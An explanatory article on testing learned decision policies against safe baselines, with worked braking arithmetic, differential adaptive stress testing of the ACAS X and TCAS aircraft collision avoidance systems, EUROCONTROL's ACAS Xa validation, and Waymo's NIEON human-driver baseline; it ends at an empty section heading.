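# Comparing a learned policy with a safe baseline policy to find where their actions differ

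## What is being compared, and why use a safe baseline?

Comparing a learned policy with a safe baseline policy is a way to test automated decision-making systems, such as driving software, aircraft collision avoidance equipment and language models. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A learned policy comes from training and is usually a neural network. It is hard to test because nobody has written down the right action for most situations. The tester therefore runs it beside a baseline policy that engineers already trust because it has a good track record, a proof of safety or a simple design. The tester then looks for inputs on which the two policies act differently, especially those on which only the learned policy fails.

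### Policies, states and scenarios

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world at one moment, from an observation, which may leave things out. For example, a car's camera image is an observation that may not show a child behind a parked van, but the child is still part of the state. At each step, the policy receives an observation and returns an action, such as braking or turning left. The world then changes, partly because of the action and partly on its own, and the next step begins. A deterministic policy always returns the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy chooses its action at random according to a set of probabilities. An episode is one complete run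 from a starting state to an end.

Reward is a number that the environment returns at each step, and training aims to maximize the average total reward per episode. Total reward can also be used to compare policies. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) run two agents from the same starting state and flag the case whenever the second agent collects more reward than the one under test. This catches dangerous behavior and also inefficient behavior, such as a robot arm finishing its task but using more energy than it needs.

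For safety, a yes-or-no verdict is more common. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of a safety property, which is a statement that some bad event never happens. In its aviation example, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The property applies to the whole run, so nobody can check a single action against it.

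A fair comparison holds everything fixed except the policy. A scenario is a starting situation plus everything the surroundings do during a run, such as the car ahead braking at the third second or a gust of wind arriving at the fifth. Corso and colleagues treat the sequence of states in a run as a function of the disturbances, once the system and the environment are fixed. If the tester swaps the policy and keeps the disturbances the same, any change in that sequence comes from the policy.

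Simulators also draw random numbers, which would make the comparison unreliable. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore defines a test case as a pair x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the starting state and the key fixes every random draw. Running a policy π on x always produces the same run, and a function O(x, π) returns pass or fail for it. An outcome difference is a case x for which O returns "fail" under the learned policy and "pass" under the baseline. Other drivers may react to the car, so their movements can differ between the two runs even though the rule by which they react stays fixed.

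### The test oracle problem

Somebody has to supply O, which software testers call a test oracle: a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to 1978 and describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck, because computers can generate test inputs far faster than people can judge the results. The oracle is trivial for a program that squares a number, but not for a robot in a crowded room. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, point out that such a robot can take several equally good paths, and that human experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in a new situation.

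Why not simply count collisions? It is a reasonable start, but a collision does not by itself show a fault in the policy. If another car swerves into the lane two metres ahead, no driver could have stopped. The tester wants to know whether the failure was avoidable, meaning that some other policy, starting from the same state, would have prevented it. A baseline that gets through the same scenario unharmed settles the matter by example. (The reverse does not hold. If both policies crash, a third might still have managed.)

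The general technique is differential testing, which McKeeman (1998) described for compilers in *Differential Testing for Software*. Engineers at Digital generated random C programs and fed each one to several compilers. If one compiler crashed, looped forever or produced a program whose output differed from the others, the engineers had a candidate bug without having to work out the correct output beforehand. A second program then shortened the test by removing statements and simplifying constants for as long as the problem persisted. It typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, sometimes after 10,000 or more compilations. McKeeman presents the method as using computer time to save human effort.

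An earlier form of this idea is the pseudo-oracle, which Barr and colleagues describe as a second version of a program, written by a separate team so that its answers can stand in for the unknown correct ones. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Agreement between two systems is neither sound nor complete, because the test passes if both make the same mistake and raises a false alarm if both are right in different ways. McKeeman ran into such false alarms immediately, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler writer.

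His results also show that a baseline can itself be wrong, since most of the bugs he found were in the comparison compilers rather than in Digital's own. If neither system is more trusted than the other, a difference shows only that at least one of them may be wrong. A safe baseline is supposed to give us reason to suspect the learned policy first, but the strength of that reason depends on how good the grounds are for trusting the baseline. Even when those grounds are good, the two policies can behave differently without one being less safe, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues say that differential testing alone does not assess how a change in behaviour affects safety.

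### What can serve as a baseline

The obvious choice of baseline is the system that the learned policy is meant to replace, which is often a set of hand-written rules. Aviation has a close parallel in TCAS, the rule-based collision avoidance system on airliners, and its successor, ACAS X. ACAS X consults large tables of costs that its designers computed in advance by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from possible outcomes to the best action in each state (*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2020). *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used TCAS as the baseline in a search for encounters that only ACAS X handles badly. An older rule-based system can also outperform learned policies. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, cite a comparison on 28 kinds of driving event in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best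 of 20 learned policies in 62%.

A lookup table like the one in ACAS X can itself be the baseline. If engineers train a small neural network to reproduce the table, perhaps because the table takes up too much memory, every entry is a reference answer. In control engineering, an optimising controller can also be the baseline. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem to find the plan that best meets its objective within stated limits. A network can learn to imitate these answers and then produce them with a fraction of the computation. In both cases the network is trained to copy the baseline, so a disagreement is a copying error, which may or may not be harmful.

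Regulators of automated driving have preferred a model of a careful human as the baseline. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes how UN Regulation 157, the 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping, uses a simulated skilled and attentive driver to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. The UN's broader rules of June 2026 also require an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

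The easiest baseline to obtain is the previous version of the same system. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe how engineers at Google run two versions of a program on the same input, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues do much the same with updates to driving software. Barr and colleagues point out that this method assumes the previous version was right about whatever the update was not meant to change. The comparison shows only what the update changed, so it misses any fault that both versions share.

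### Action, path and outcome

Two policies can differ in their actions, their paths and their outcomes. A state in which they choose different actions, such as one braking and the other not, is a disagreement state. Their paths can then differ too, because a car that brakes later will be in a different place after two seconds. Their outcomes differ if one run ends in failure and the other does not. People easily assume that different actions mean different outcomes, so it helps to work through a case small enough to do by hand.

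A car approaches a stopped obstacle at speed v. The state consists of the car's speed and its gap to the obstacle. A car that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The baseline brakes gently, at 4 m/s², and starts when the gap has shrunk to v²/8 metres. This is exactly its stopping distance, so at every speed it stops just as it reaches the obstacle, which counts here as stopping safely. (A real baseline would keep a margin, but this example omits it to simplify the arithmetic.) The learned policy has learned a cruder rule. It brakes hard, at 8 m/s², once the gap is 30 m, whatever the speed. It always has 30 m in which to stop, and it needs v²/16 metres.

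The policies disagree when one brakes and the other does not. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the baseline starts to brake at 20²/8 = 50 m and the learned policy at 30 m, so they disagree for every gap between 30 and 50 m. Their paths also differ. From the 50 m mark, the baseline takes five seconds to stop. The learned policy continues at full speed for one second, then brakes for two and a half seconds and stops after another 25 m, with 5 m to spare. The outcomes are the same because neither car hits anything.

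At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the learned policy needs 625/16 ≈ 39 m to stop but has only 30 m, so it reaches the obstacle at √(25² − 2 × 8 × 30) = √145 ≈ 12 m/s. The baseline, which began to brake at 78 m, stops in time.

| Approach speed | Baseline starts braking at | Gaps at which the two disagree | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 12.5 to 30 m | stops 23.8 m short |
| 15.5 m/s | 30 m | none | stops 15 m short |
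| 20 m/s | 50 m | 30 to 50 m | stops 5 m short |
| 22 m/s | 60.5 m | 30 to 60.5 m | hits at 2 m/s |
| 25 m/s | 78.1 m | 30 to 78.1 m | hits at 12 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 112.5 m | 30 to 112.5 m | hits at 20.5 m/s |

The two policies start braking at the same gap only when v²/8 = 30, at about 15.5 m/s. At every other speed, there are states where they disagree. Below 15.5 m/s, the learned policy brakes first, so the disagreement reflects extra caution. The outcome differs only when v²/16 exceeds 30, above about 21.9 m/s. On a street where nobody drives faster than 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the policies would disagree on every approach, but the outcomes would be the same. The risk from the disagreement depends on how often cars approach faster than about 21.9 m/s.

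The number of disagreements depends on what the tester compares. If the tester had compared braking force rather than only whether the car brakes, the two policies would also disagree in every state where both brake, including those at 15.5 m/s.

The starting state also affects the comparison. At 25 m/s, the baseline can avoid the crash by braking from 78 m away. The crash remains avoidable until the gap falls to 39 m, the shortest distance in which the car can stop when braking at 8 m/s². If the test instead starts at 30 m, both policies crash, but the learned policy looks safer because it hits the obstacle at 12 m/s, while the baseline, which brakes more gently, hits it at nearly 20 m/s.

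### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop comparison gives both policies the same state and records the actions they choose without carrying them out, so neither action affects later states. In a closed-loop comparison, each policy's actions are carried out and change the states it meets later. The disagreement column in the table is open loop, and the last column is closed loop.

Suppose a tester has only a log of the baseline's drive from 25 m/s and checks what the learned policy would do in each logged state. The two policies would disagree over the long stretch from 78 m to 30 m, where the baseline brakes and the learned policy would not. At 30 m the learned policy would brake hard, but by then the baseline has slowed the car to 15.5 m/s, a speed from which the learned policy stops easily. The learned policy gets into trouble when it is 30 m away and still doing 25 m/s, and that state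 is not in the log. The baseline passes the 30 m mark at 15.5 m/s from any higher starting speed, so logs that start at 21 m/s and 23 m/s differ only in the length of the disagreement, which is 25 m in the first and 36 m in the second. They don't show that the learned policy would stop from 21 m/s but crash from 23 m/s.

Recorded driving data have the same defect on a large scale. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes open-loop evaluation, which scores a policy on the states an expert reached, from closed-loop evaluation, which scores it on the states it reaches by itself. Open-loop scores also tend to penalize valid alternatives, since a good path that differs from the recorded one counts as an error.

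Testers accept this because open-loop tests are quick and repeatable, while closed-loop simulation can take hours per model and gives results that vary from run to run. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, tested whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance. Across seven driving models, distance from the recorded path had no reliable relation to closed-loop performance (a rank correlation of −0.36, well within chance). The model that stayed closest to the recorded path ranked second to last in closed loop. An open-loop score that checks each plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress predicted closed-loop performance much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. That is a small sample, and the two rankings still differed in places. One very cautious model ranked third in open loop but fifth in closed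 loop, where it was penalized for driving too slowly.

The gap can be wide for turns at junctions. Gao and colleagues tested four driving models, which handled 86 to 95% of turns correctly when planning from single moments of recorded human driving. When the models drove by themselves in simulators, they passed only 9 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient.

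The usual explanation is compounding error. The policy makes a small mistake, which takes it to a state slightly unlike those in its training data, where it makes a larger one. The measurements fit this explanation, at least inside junctions. When one of the models planned from recorded positions, its plan strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3% of frames. When it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving, the figure was 12%. Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of small errors directly, by rotating the car by 4° at the entrance to junctions where three of the models normally completed the turn. Rotation alone, in the direction to which each model was sensitive, made it fail between a fifth and a third of these turns, while moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

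## How does a search find scenarios where only the newer system fails?

A closed-loop comparison needs scenarios to run, but if both systems are good, nearly every scenario ends safely under both. Still, a new system that is safer on average can do worse in particular cases. MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared versions 7.0 and 7.1 of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners. When the newer version changed the vertical distance between two passing aircraft, it increased that distance 91% of the time and reduced it the other 9%. The laboratory also evaluated a change to TCAS proposed in 2004, and noted that a fix for one type of encounter often makes the system worse in others.

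In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues built a search for encounters in which a prototype of the newer ACAS X lets two aircraft come dangerously close but TCAS does not.

### The two systems

Both systems track nearby aircraft. Typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, they instruct the pilot to change or limit the aircraft's vertical speed, but never to turn. These instructions, called resolution advisories, range from "do not climb" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute". The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages to avoid sending both in the same vertical direction.

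TCAS chooses an advisory by estimating the time left until the aircraft are closest and comparing it with fixed thresholds. ACAS X uses cost tables that its designers computed by optimisation, not a neural network. It still resembles a learned policy in that nobody wrote down its action for each state. The designers wrote a reward function and a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and a computer worked out the actions. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) describes this as a form of reinforcement learning in which the model is known in advance. The designers then studied the resulting behaviour in simulation, changed the reward function and repeated the process.

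The search would work just as well on a neural network, including the networks that engineers have trained to replace such tables, because it doesn't depend on the internals of the system under test. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X and TCAS from the US Federal Aviation Administration as compiled programs with identical input and output interfaces, so they could swap one for the other in a simulator without knowing how either worked.

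### One random seed for two simulators

Each simulated encounter involves two aircraft and lasts up to 50 one-second steps. The randomness comes from the pilots' behavior. When no advisory is active, a statistical model generates each pilot's changes in speed, climb and turn. A pilot who receives an advisory always obeys it, after five seconds for the first advisory and three for any later one, but turns and speed changes stay random while the pilot follows it. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

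A tester could generate encounters at random, run each one with both systems and keep those where only ACAS X fails, but this wastes most of the computing time on encounters that end safely. The tester could instead search for ACAS X failures and then replay each one with TCAS. Because that search doesn't use TCAS's results, it may concentrate on encounters that neither system could resolve.

Differential adaptive stress testing searches with two copies of the simulator that are identical except that one contains ACAS X and the other TCAS. At every step, both copies receive the same random seed, a number that determines all the random draws for that step. As long as the two systems issue the same advisories, the pilots do the same things in both copies.

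Once the advisories differ, the aircraft end up in different positions. The probabilities of the pilots' next moves depend on where the aircraft are and what they are doing, so the same seed can now produce a different turn in each copy. The comparison is fully controlled only up to the first difference in advisories. After that, part of a difference in outcome may come from pilots behaving differently by chance in the two copies. Forcing identical moves would avoid this, but a pilot might then carry out a manoeuvre that no longer fits the situation.

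### Scoring a scenario

The search is a sequential decision problem of the kind that reinforcement learning solves. The search algorithm is the learner, and ACAS X and TCAS are part of its environment. At each second, the algorithm chooses a seed, which determines what the pilots do next. It tries to maximize the total reward it collects.

Let F be a large fixed reward for a failure. Let d₁ be the closest distance between the aircraft in the ACAS X copy and d₂ the closest distance in the TCAS copy. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of what the pilots do in one step in each copy. The reward has five terms:

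- +F if the ACAS X run ends in a near mid-air collision
- −d₁ if the ACAS X run ends without one
- −F if the TCAS run ends in a near mid-air collision
- +d₂ if the TCAS run ends without one
- log p₁ + log p₂ at each step before the end

Leaving the last term aside, there are four possible results.

| ACAS X run | TCAS run | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| fails | safe | F + d₂ |
| safe | safe | d₂ − d₁ |
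| fails | fails | 0 |
| safe | fails | −F − d₁ |

The distances guide the search before it has found any failure. Suppose both runs are safe in each of two scenarios. In the first, the aircraft pass 3,000 feet apart with ACAS X and 3,500 feet apart with TCAS, for a reward of 500. In the second, they pass 800 feet apart with ACAS X and 3,000 feet apart with TCAS, for a reward of 2,200. The second is closer to a scenario where only ACAS X fails, so the search spends more time on variations of it. Without the distances, both scenarios would score zero, and the search would have no basis for favoring either one.

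F has to be large enough to outweigh the distances. If ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart, the reward is F + 600. A harmless scenario with distances of 1,000 feet under ACAS X and 9,000 feet under TCAS earns 8,000. If F were less than 7,400, the search would rank the harmless scenario higher.

The fifth term gives likely scenarios a higher score, which matters because almost any collision avoidance system fails if a pilot suddenly dives at the other aircraft as they pass. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Two steps with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 have a joint probability of 0.001, and the natural logarithms of 0.1 and 0.01, −2.3 and −4.6, add up to −6.9. Two steps that each have a probability of 0.1 get a higher total, −4.6. Because the pilots' commands vary continuously, Lee and colleagues used probability densities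 instead of probabilities. The resulting totals can rank scenarios, but they aren't the logarithms of the scenarios' actual probabilities.

### Tree search over seeds

Many search methods save the simulator's state at a promising moment and return to it later. That was impossible here because both programs keep an internal memory of the encounter that the tester cannot read or set. The longer journal article, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explains that the algorithm can use the list of seeds so far in place of the hidden state. To return to the twelfth second of a run, the algorithm restarts the encounter and feeds in the same twelve seeds.

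The algorithm is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds up a tree of possible futures by running many simulations. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, each branch is a seed, and each node is a list of seeds. One iteration works as follows:

1. The algorithm starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node it either tries a new seed or reuses an old one. It may try a new one only if it has so far tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there, where N is the number of visits to that node. The limit is about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 450 after 3,000.
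2. If it reuses a seed, it picks the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward collected from that point on in earlier runs that used the seed, n is the number of those runs, and c is a constant, set to 100. The second part of the formula is larger for seeds that the algorithm has rarely tried.
3. When it reaches a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it and completes the run with random seeds.
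4. It uses the rewards from the run to update Q for each seed that it chose on the way down.

The limit in the first step forces the algorithm to return to seeds it has already tried. Without the limit, it could choose a new seed on every visit, because there are so many, and never learn which openings tend to lead to failure. The algorithm also records the best complete run separately, because that run often comes from the random stage and the tree does not store it.

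A drawback of seeds is that neighbouring numbers produce unrelated results. Seed 41 might produce a gentle left turn and seed 42 a steep climb. The algorithm therefore can't make a promising turn slightly tighter. It can only keep a promising opening and draw the rest again.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* also compared tree search with random sampling on ACAS X alone, giving both the same computing time and the same 100 starting situations. Tree search still did far better: it found more near mid-air collisions as the computing time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the times tested. The algorithm did not need to change to compare two systems, because the pair of simulators still takes one seed and returns one reward.

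### What the search found

Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations, drawn from a statistical model fitted to radar records of US air traffic. Each search ran 3,000 iterations and took about three hours on one processor, twice as long as a search with a single system. Together, the searches took about 8,100 processor hours. The algorithm returned the ten highest-scoring runs from each starting situation, or 27,000 runs in all. Of these, 28 contained a near mid-air collision, and these 28 runs came from only 10 of the starting situations.

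The same group's search for failures of ACAS X alone found them from 18 of 100 starts. That search tested an earlier prototype of ACAS X, so the drop may reflect later improvements to it as well as the added condition that TCAS must succeed.

In one of the 28 encounters, the first aircraft flies roughly straight and level. The second turns, which shortens the time until they meet, and climbs at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X advises the second aircraft to stop climbing, but it gains another 400 feet in the five seconds before the pilot reacts. The pilot then slows the climb at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or about 8 feet per second every second, which takes ten more seconds and another 400 feet. Leveling off therefore takes about 15 seconds and 800 feet, which is too long to keep the aircraft from coming within the near-collision limits 45 seconds into the encounter. Each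 second of delay adds about 80 feet to the climb, and the vertical limit for a near collision is only 100 feet. TCAS issued advisories to both aircraft earlier and kept them apart.

ACAS X alerts late to avoid unnecessary alerts, and Lee and colleagues describe this kind of failure as a drawback of that choice. In another encounter, the late advisory is worse than none. The upper aircraft is descending and the lower one is climbing, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X tells both to level off, but they pass through each other's altitude before they can. ACAS X then strengthens its original advisories, telling the aircraft that started on top, now the lower one, to climb and the other to descend, which brings them back together. TCAS issues no advisory in this encounter, and the aircraft pass safely.

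Lee and colleagues nevertheless judge ACAS X to be much safer than TCAS overall. All 28 failures came from situations that they consider very rare in real operations, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* cites much larger simulations of the same ACAS X prototype. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 20% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS across about six million encounters from the US traffic model, and 17% lower across 75 million encounters from a different set. ACAS X also alerted about half as often.

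A reversed search, with TCAS as the system under test and ACAS X as the baseline, found 39 failures from 22 starts. The number of starts is more useful, because the ten runs returned from each start may be variations on the same encounter. Neither figure is a failure rate, but both are consistent with the results of the large simulations.

In several of the TCAS failures, TCAS alerted too late. In one, two aircraft approach almost head-on at nearly the same altitude. TCAS issues its first advisories just as the aircraft cross in altitude, so obeying them brings the aircraft back toward the same altitude. TCAS then reverses the advisories, but the aircraft cross again before the pilots respond, and the near collision happens at the third crossing. ACAS X alerts slightly earlier and avoids it.

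### Running both systems on a representative sample

The European validation of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS directly, used the other approach and ran both systems on a very large sample of encounters (EUROCONTROL, *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report*, 2022). EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, collected radar data covering more than 12 million flight hours, built a statistical model of close encounters from it, and used the model to generate nine million new ones. It ran these encounters with ACAS Xa and with TCAS, under various assumptions about equipment and pilots. Running the roughly 140 million combinations took about three months on cloud computers.

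Because both systems faced the same encounters, EUROCONTROL could use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. The test counts how often each system fails when the other succeeds, and ignores encounters in which both succeed or both fail. Suppose exactly one system fails in each of 20 encounters, and in 15 of them it is ACAS Xa. If the two systems were equally good, ACAS Xa would account for 15 or more of the 20 failures only about 2% of the time.

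ACAS Xa performed better overall. Of the near mid-air collisions that would occur with no avoidance system, 4.9% remained with TCAS and between 3.7% and 4.2% with ACAS Xa, an improvement of 16 to 24% depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast their positions. If one pilot ignored the advisories, the improvement was about 47%.

EUROCONTROL also looked specifically for areas in which ACAS Xa did worse and found five. Four concerned when ACAS Xa alerts and how far it moves aircraft off their paths. For example, it issued advisories in 85% of very close encounters, against 97% for TCAS, although simulations showed no harm to safety. The fifth was a higher risk of collision than with TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a system and both pilots obeyed it, a difference found with more than 99% confidence. EUROCONTROL traced it to encounters in which one aircraft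 chases another vertically. In some of these, ACAS Xa issued a level-off instruction that required one aircraft to cross the other's altitude, which left them much too close. This loss of safety was about a tenth the size of the overall benefit, and EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa.

A large enough representative sample can therefore uncover a specific weakness too. Of the nine million encounters, 6.6 million were in this altitude band with both aircraft equipped. EUROCONTROL needed that many because failures are rare when both aircraft have a system and both pilots obey it. Across all altitudes, only about 4 of some 2,280 near mid-air collisions remained.

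Lee and colleagues ran a search of similar size, with about 8.1 million pairs of runs. The search concentrated on scenarios that seemed likely to make ACAS X fail and TCAS succeed, so its counts are a poor guide to how often that happens. EUROCONTROL used encounters that followed the pattern of real traffic, and could weight the results to estimate rates.

A failure in one encounter does not necessarily indicate a general weakness. In another of the 28 encounters, the pilots made no vertical manoeuvres. The aircraft turned towards each other, and ACAS X issued its advisories only nine seconds before the near collision. TCAS alerted earlier and resolved the encounter. However, *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* reports tests of 50,000 encounters that involved turns but no changes in vertical speed, each repeated 20 times with random sensor errors.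 All would have been near mid-air collisions without an avoidance system. ACAS Xa failed in about 1 run in 20,000, compared with about 1 in 500 for TCAS, which usually failed because it alerted too late. These encounters did not follow real traffic patterns, and the ACAS Xa software was a different version, but the gap is wide enough that a general weakness in turns is unlikely.

There is still no up-to-date standard for how much of this testing is enough. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) addressed the introduction of ACAS Xa in European airspace. EUROCAE's *WG-75 SG-3*, a working group that writes aviation standards, considers the existing international guidance on validation outdated and very permissive, and aims to have a replacement by the end of 2026.

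### What the search can miss or exaggerate

Some of the scenarios that the search returns may never occur. In the turning encounter, the aircraft begin by heading away from each other while already turning back, and Lee and colleagues could not explain how they would have reached that position. The reward does not penalise an odd start because it scores only the steps that follow. The density scores are also hard to interpret. The encounter with the turning, climbing aircraft had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the one in which the aircraft crossed and then came back together. The first therefore scored as far more likely, yet experts still considered it very rare. Someone who knows the traffic has to review the results before they are used to guide a design change.

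The results also depend on the simulator, which Lee and colleagues describe as medium-fidelity. Its sensors had no noise, which may have hidden some failures, particularly those of ACAS X. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* added sensor errors to encounters with changes in vertical speed. The probability of a near mid-air collision rose by about 70% with TCAS and 120% with ACAS Xa, though it was still 11% lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS. The optimisation may have fitted ACAS Xa too closely to conditions without such errors, which would explain the larger increase.

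The simulated pilots also followed advisories more reliably than real pilots do. The same paper cites European radar data showing that, eight seconds after the alert, pilots had ignored 10% of first advisories or moved the wrong way. In the paper's simulations, pilots' failure to respond affected safety much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. However, the simulator was too pessimistic in leaving out the effect of the warnings about nearby traffic that real systems give before an advisory, which make pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards the other aircraft.

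Lee and colleagues also steered the search away from one kind of failure by adding a large penalty for encounters in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory, for example by diving after an instruction to climb. In the simulator, this can happen during the seconds before the pilot starts to obey. The ACAS X team already knew about these failures and wanted to see others. The penalty was sensible, because otherwise one familiar failure could fill the results. But it means that the 28 failures do not fully show where ACAS X does worse, even within the simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reports the same 28 without mentioning the penalty, so readers could easily assume that the search was unrestricted.

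Like any comparison of two systems, the search can miss faults that both share. When the group searched for failures of ACAS X alone in encounters with three aircraft, it found cases in which all three received conflicting messages about who should climb and who should descend. The aircraft then all flew at the same vertical rate and converged without gaining vertical separation. The messages pass between pairs of aircraft, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on the problem. If both systems fail in such an encounter, the two failure rewards cancel, so the differential search is unlikely to report it.

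## Can a model of a careful human driver serve as the baseline?

TCAS was a convenient baseline for ACAS X because it was already a program that could run in a simulator. An automated car replaces a human driver, and nobody can test the same person in thousands of crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, therefore compares its automated driving system, the Waymo Driver, with a computer model of a human driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes an early form of this test, in which the simulated driver's response time, steering and braking came from recordings of real drivers.

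Waymo had also compared the Waymo Driver with real people by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating what it would have done in place of the drivers involved. But some of those drivers may have been drunk, drowsy or distracted, as Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* points out, so doing better than they did is a low standard.

### The NIEON model

In 2022 Waymo introduced NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a driver who is sober and awake and watches the road ahead throughout a conflict. A conflict is a situation in which two road users are likely to collide unless one of them brakes or swerves. The model needs one rule for when the driver reacts and another for what the driver does.

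Response time is harder to measure on the road than in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when a light comes on, because road events often have no clear starting point. A car that drifts towards the next lane, for example, may be changing lanes or just drifting. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) sets out the idea behind NIEON's solution. In this approach, response time starts when the driver first gets evidence that contradicts what they expected, and the driver responds once enough of this evidence has built up.

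The response therefore takes longer when the situation develops slowly. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe the rule as a straight line:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. Waymo fitted the line to recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. Suppose a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.6 (invented values). If the car ahead brakes so hard that the event lasts only half a second, the driver responds after 0.8 seconds. If the event lasts three seconds, the driver responds after 2.3 seconds. A fixed response time between these two would be too slow for the first case and too fast for the second.

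Waymo adjusts how hard the test is by changing a, which is roughly like choosing a quicker or slower human driver. Lowering this value by 0.2 seconds makes the simulated driver react 4 metres earlier at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Waymo uses a lower value, and so a stricter standard, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

Nobody drives as well as NIEON, for two reasons. For the evasive manoeuvre, the simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever gives the best outcome, while a real driver has to pick one without knowing how the others would have turned out. Real drivers also sometimes look away from the road to adjust the controls or reach for something.

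### Collision avoidance testing

Waymo runs the comparison before it lets its cars drive in a new area without a human behind the wheel, and again for new software. In every scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to respond.

To build the set of scenarios, engineers list combinations of road users, road layouts and manoeuvres, and drop those that cannot lead to a conflict. They check the list against police crash databases, dashcam footage and recordings from Waymo's own cars. They also look for how each new area differs. Before the San Francisco launch, for example, Kusano and colleagues found that scenes with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more common there than in suburban Chandler, so they added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path.

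Most scenarios start on a closed test track, where staff act out the conflict at a safe distance or with mannequins while a car's sensors record it. Engineers can then change the positions and speeds of the other road users in the recording to make a collision more likely. They build a scenario entirely in software if it would be too dangerous to stage or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram.

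The Waymo Driver's software then drives through each scenario in simulation, with delays added to match the slower end of its computing times on the road. The run with the simulated human, NIEON, keeps all of the Waymo Driver's behavior before the conflict, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Both therefore enter the conflict at the same speed and place, so the comparison measures only how they respond.

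A scenario cannot distinguish good drivers from bad ones if every driver crashes or none does. Kusano and colleagues therefore run NIEON with several response times. They add scenarios to any group in which the slower versions do not crash significantly more often than the faster ones.

The acceptance criterion uses two counts, collisions and serious injury events. The collision count includes only collisions that involve the front of the car while it is moving. A collision counts as a serious injury event if a model estimates, from the speed and direction of impact, that the probability of a serious injury is at least 5% between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, or 1.5% for a child on foot. The Waymo Driver must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every "safety group", a set of similar conflicts such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. It must also do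 so for all vehicle conflicts combined and for all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined.

For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups. The Waymo Driver met the criterion in every group, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the number of collisions for either driver.

Waymo reports two checks on the test itself. It repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins, and required the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as occurred there. It also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a human test driver had taken over from the system on public roads. The scenario set had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%), many of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but that is a large share to miss for a set that was supposed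 to be representative.

### Results on reconstructed fatal crashes

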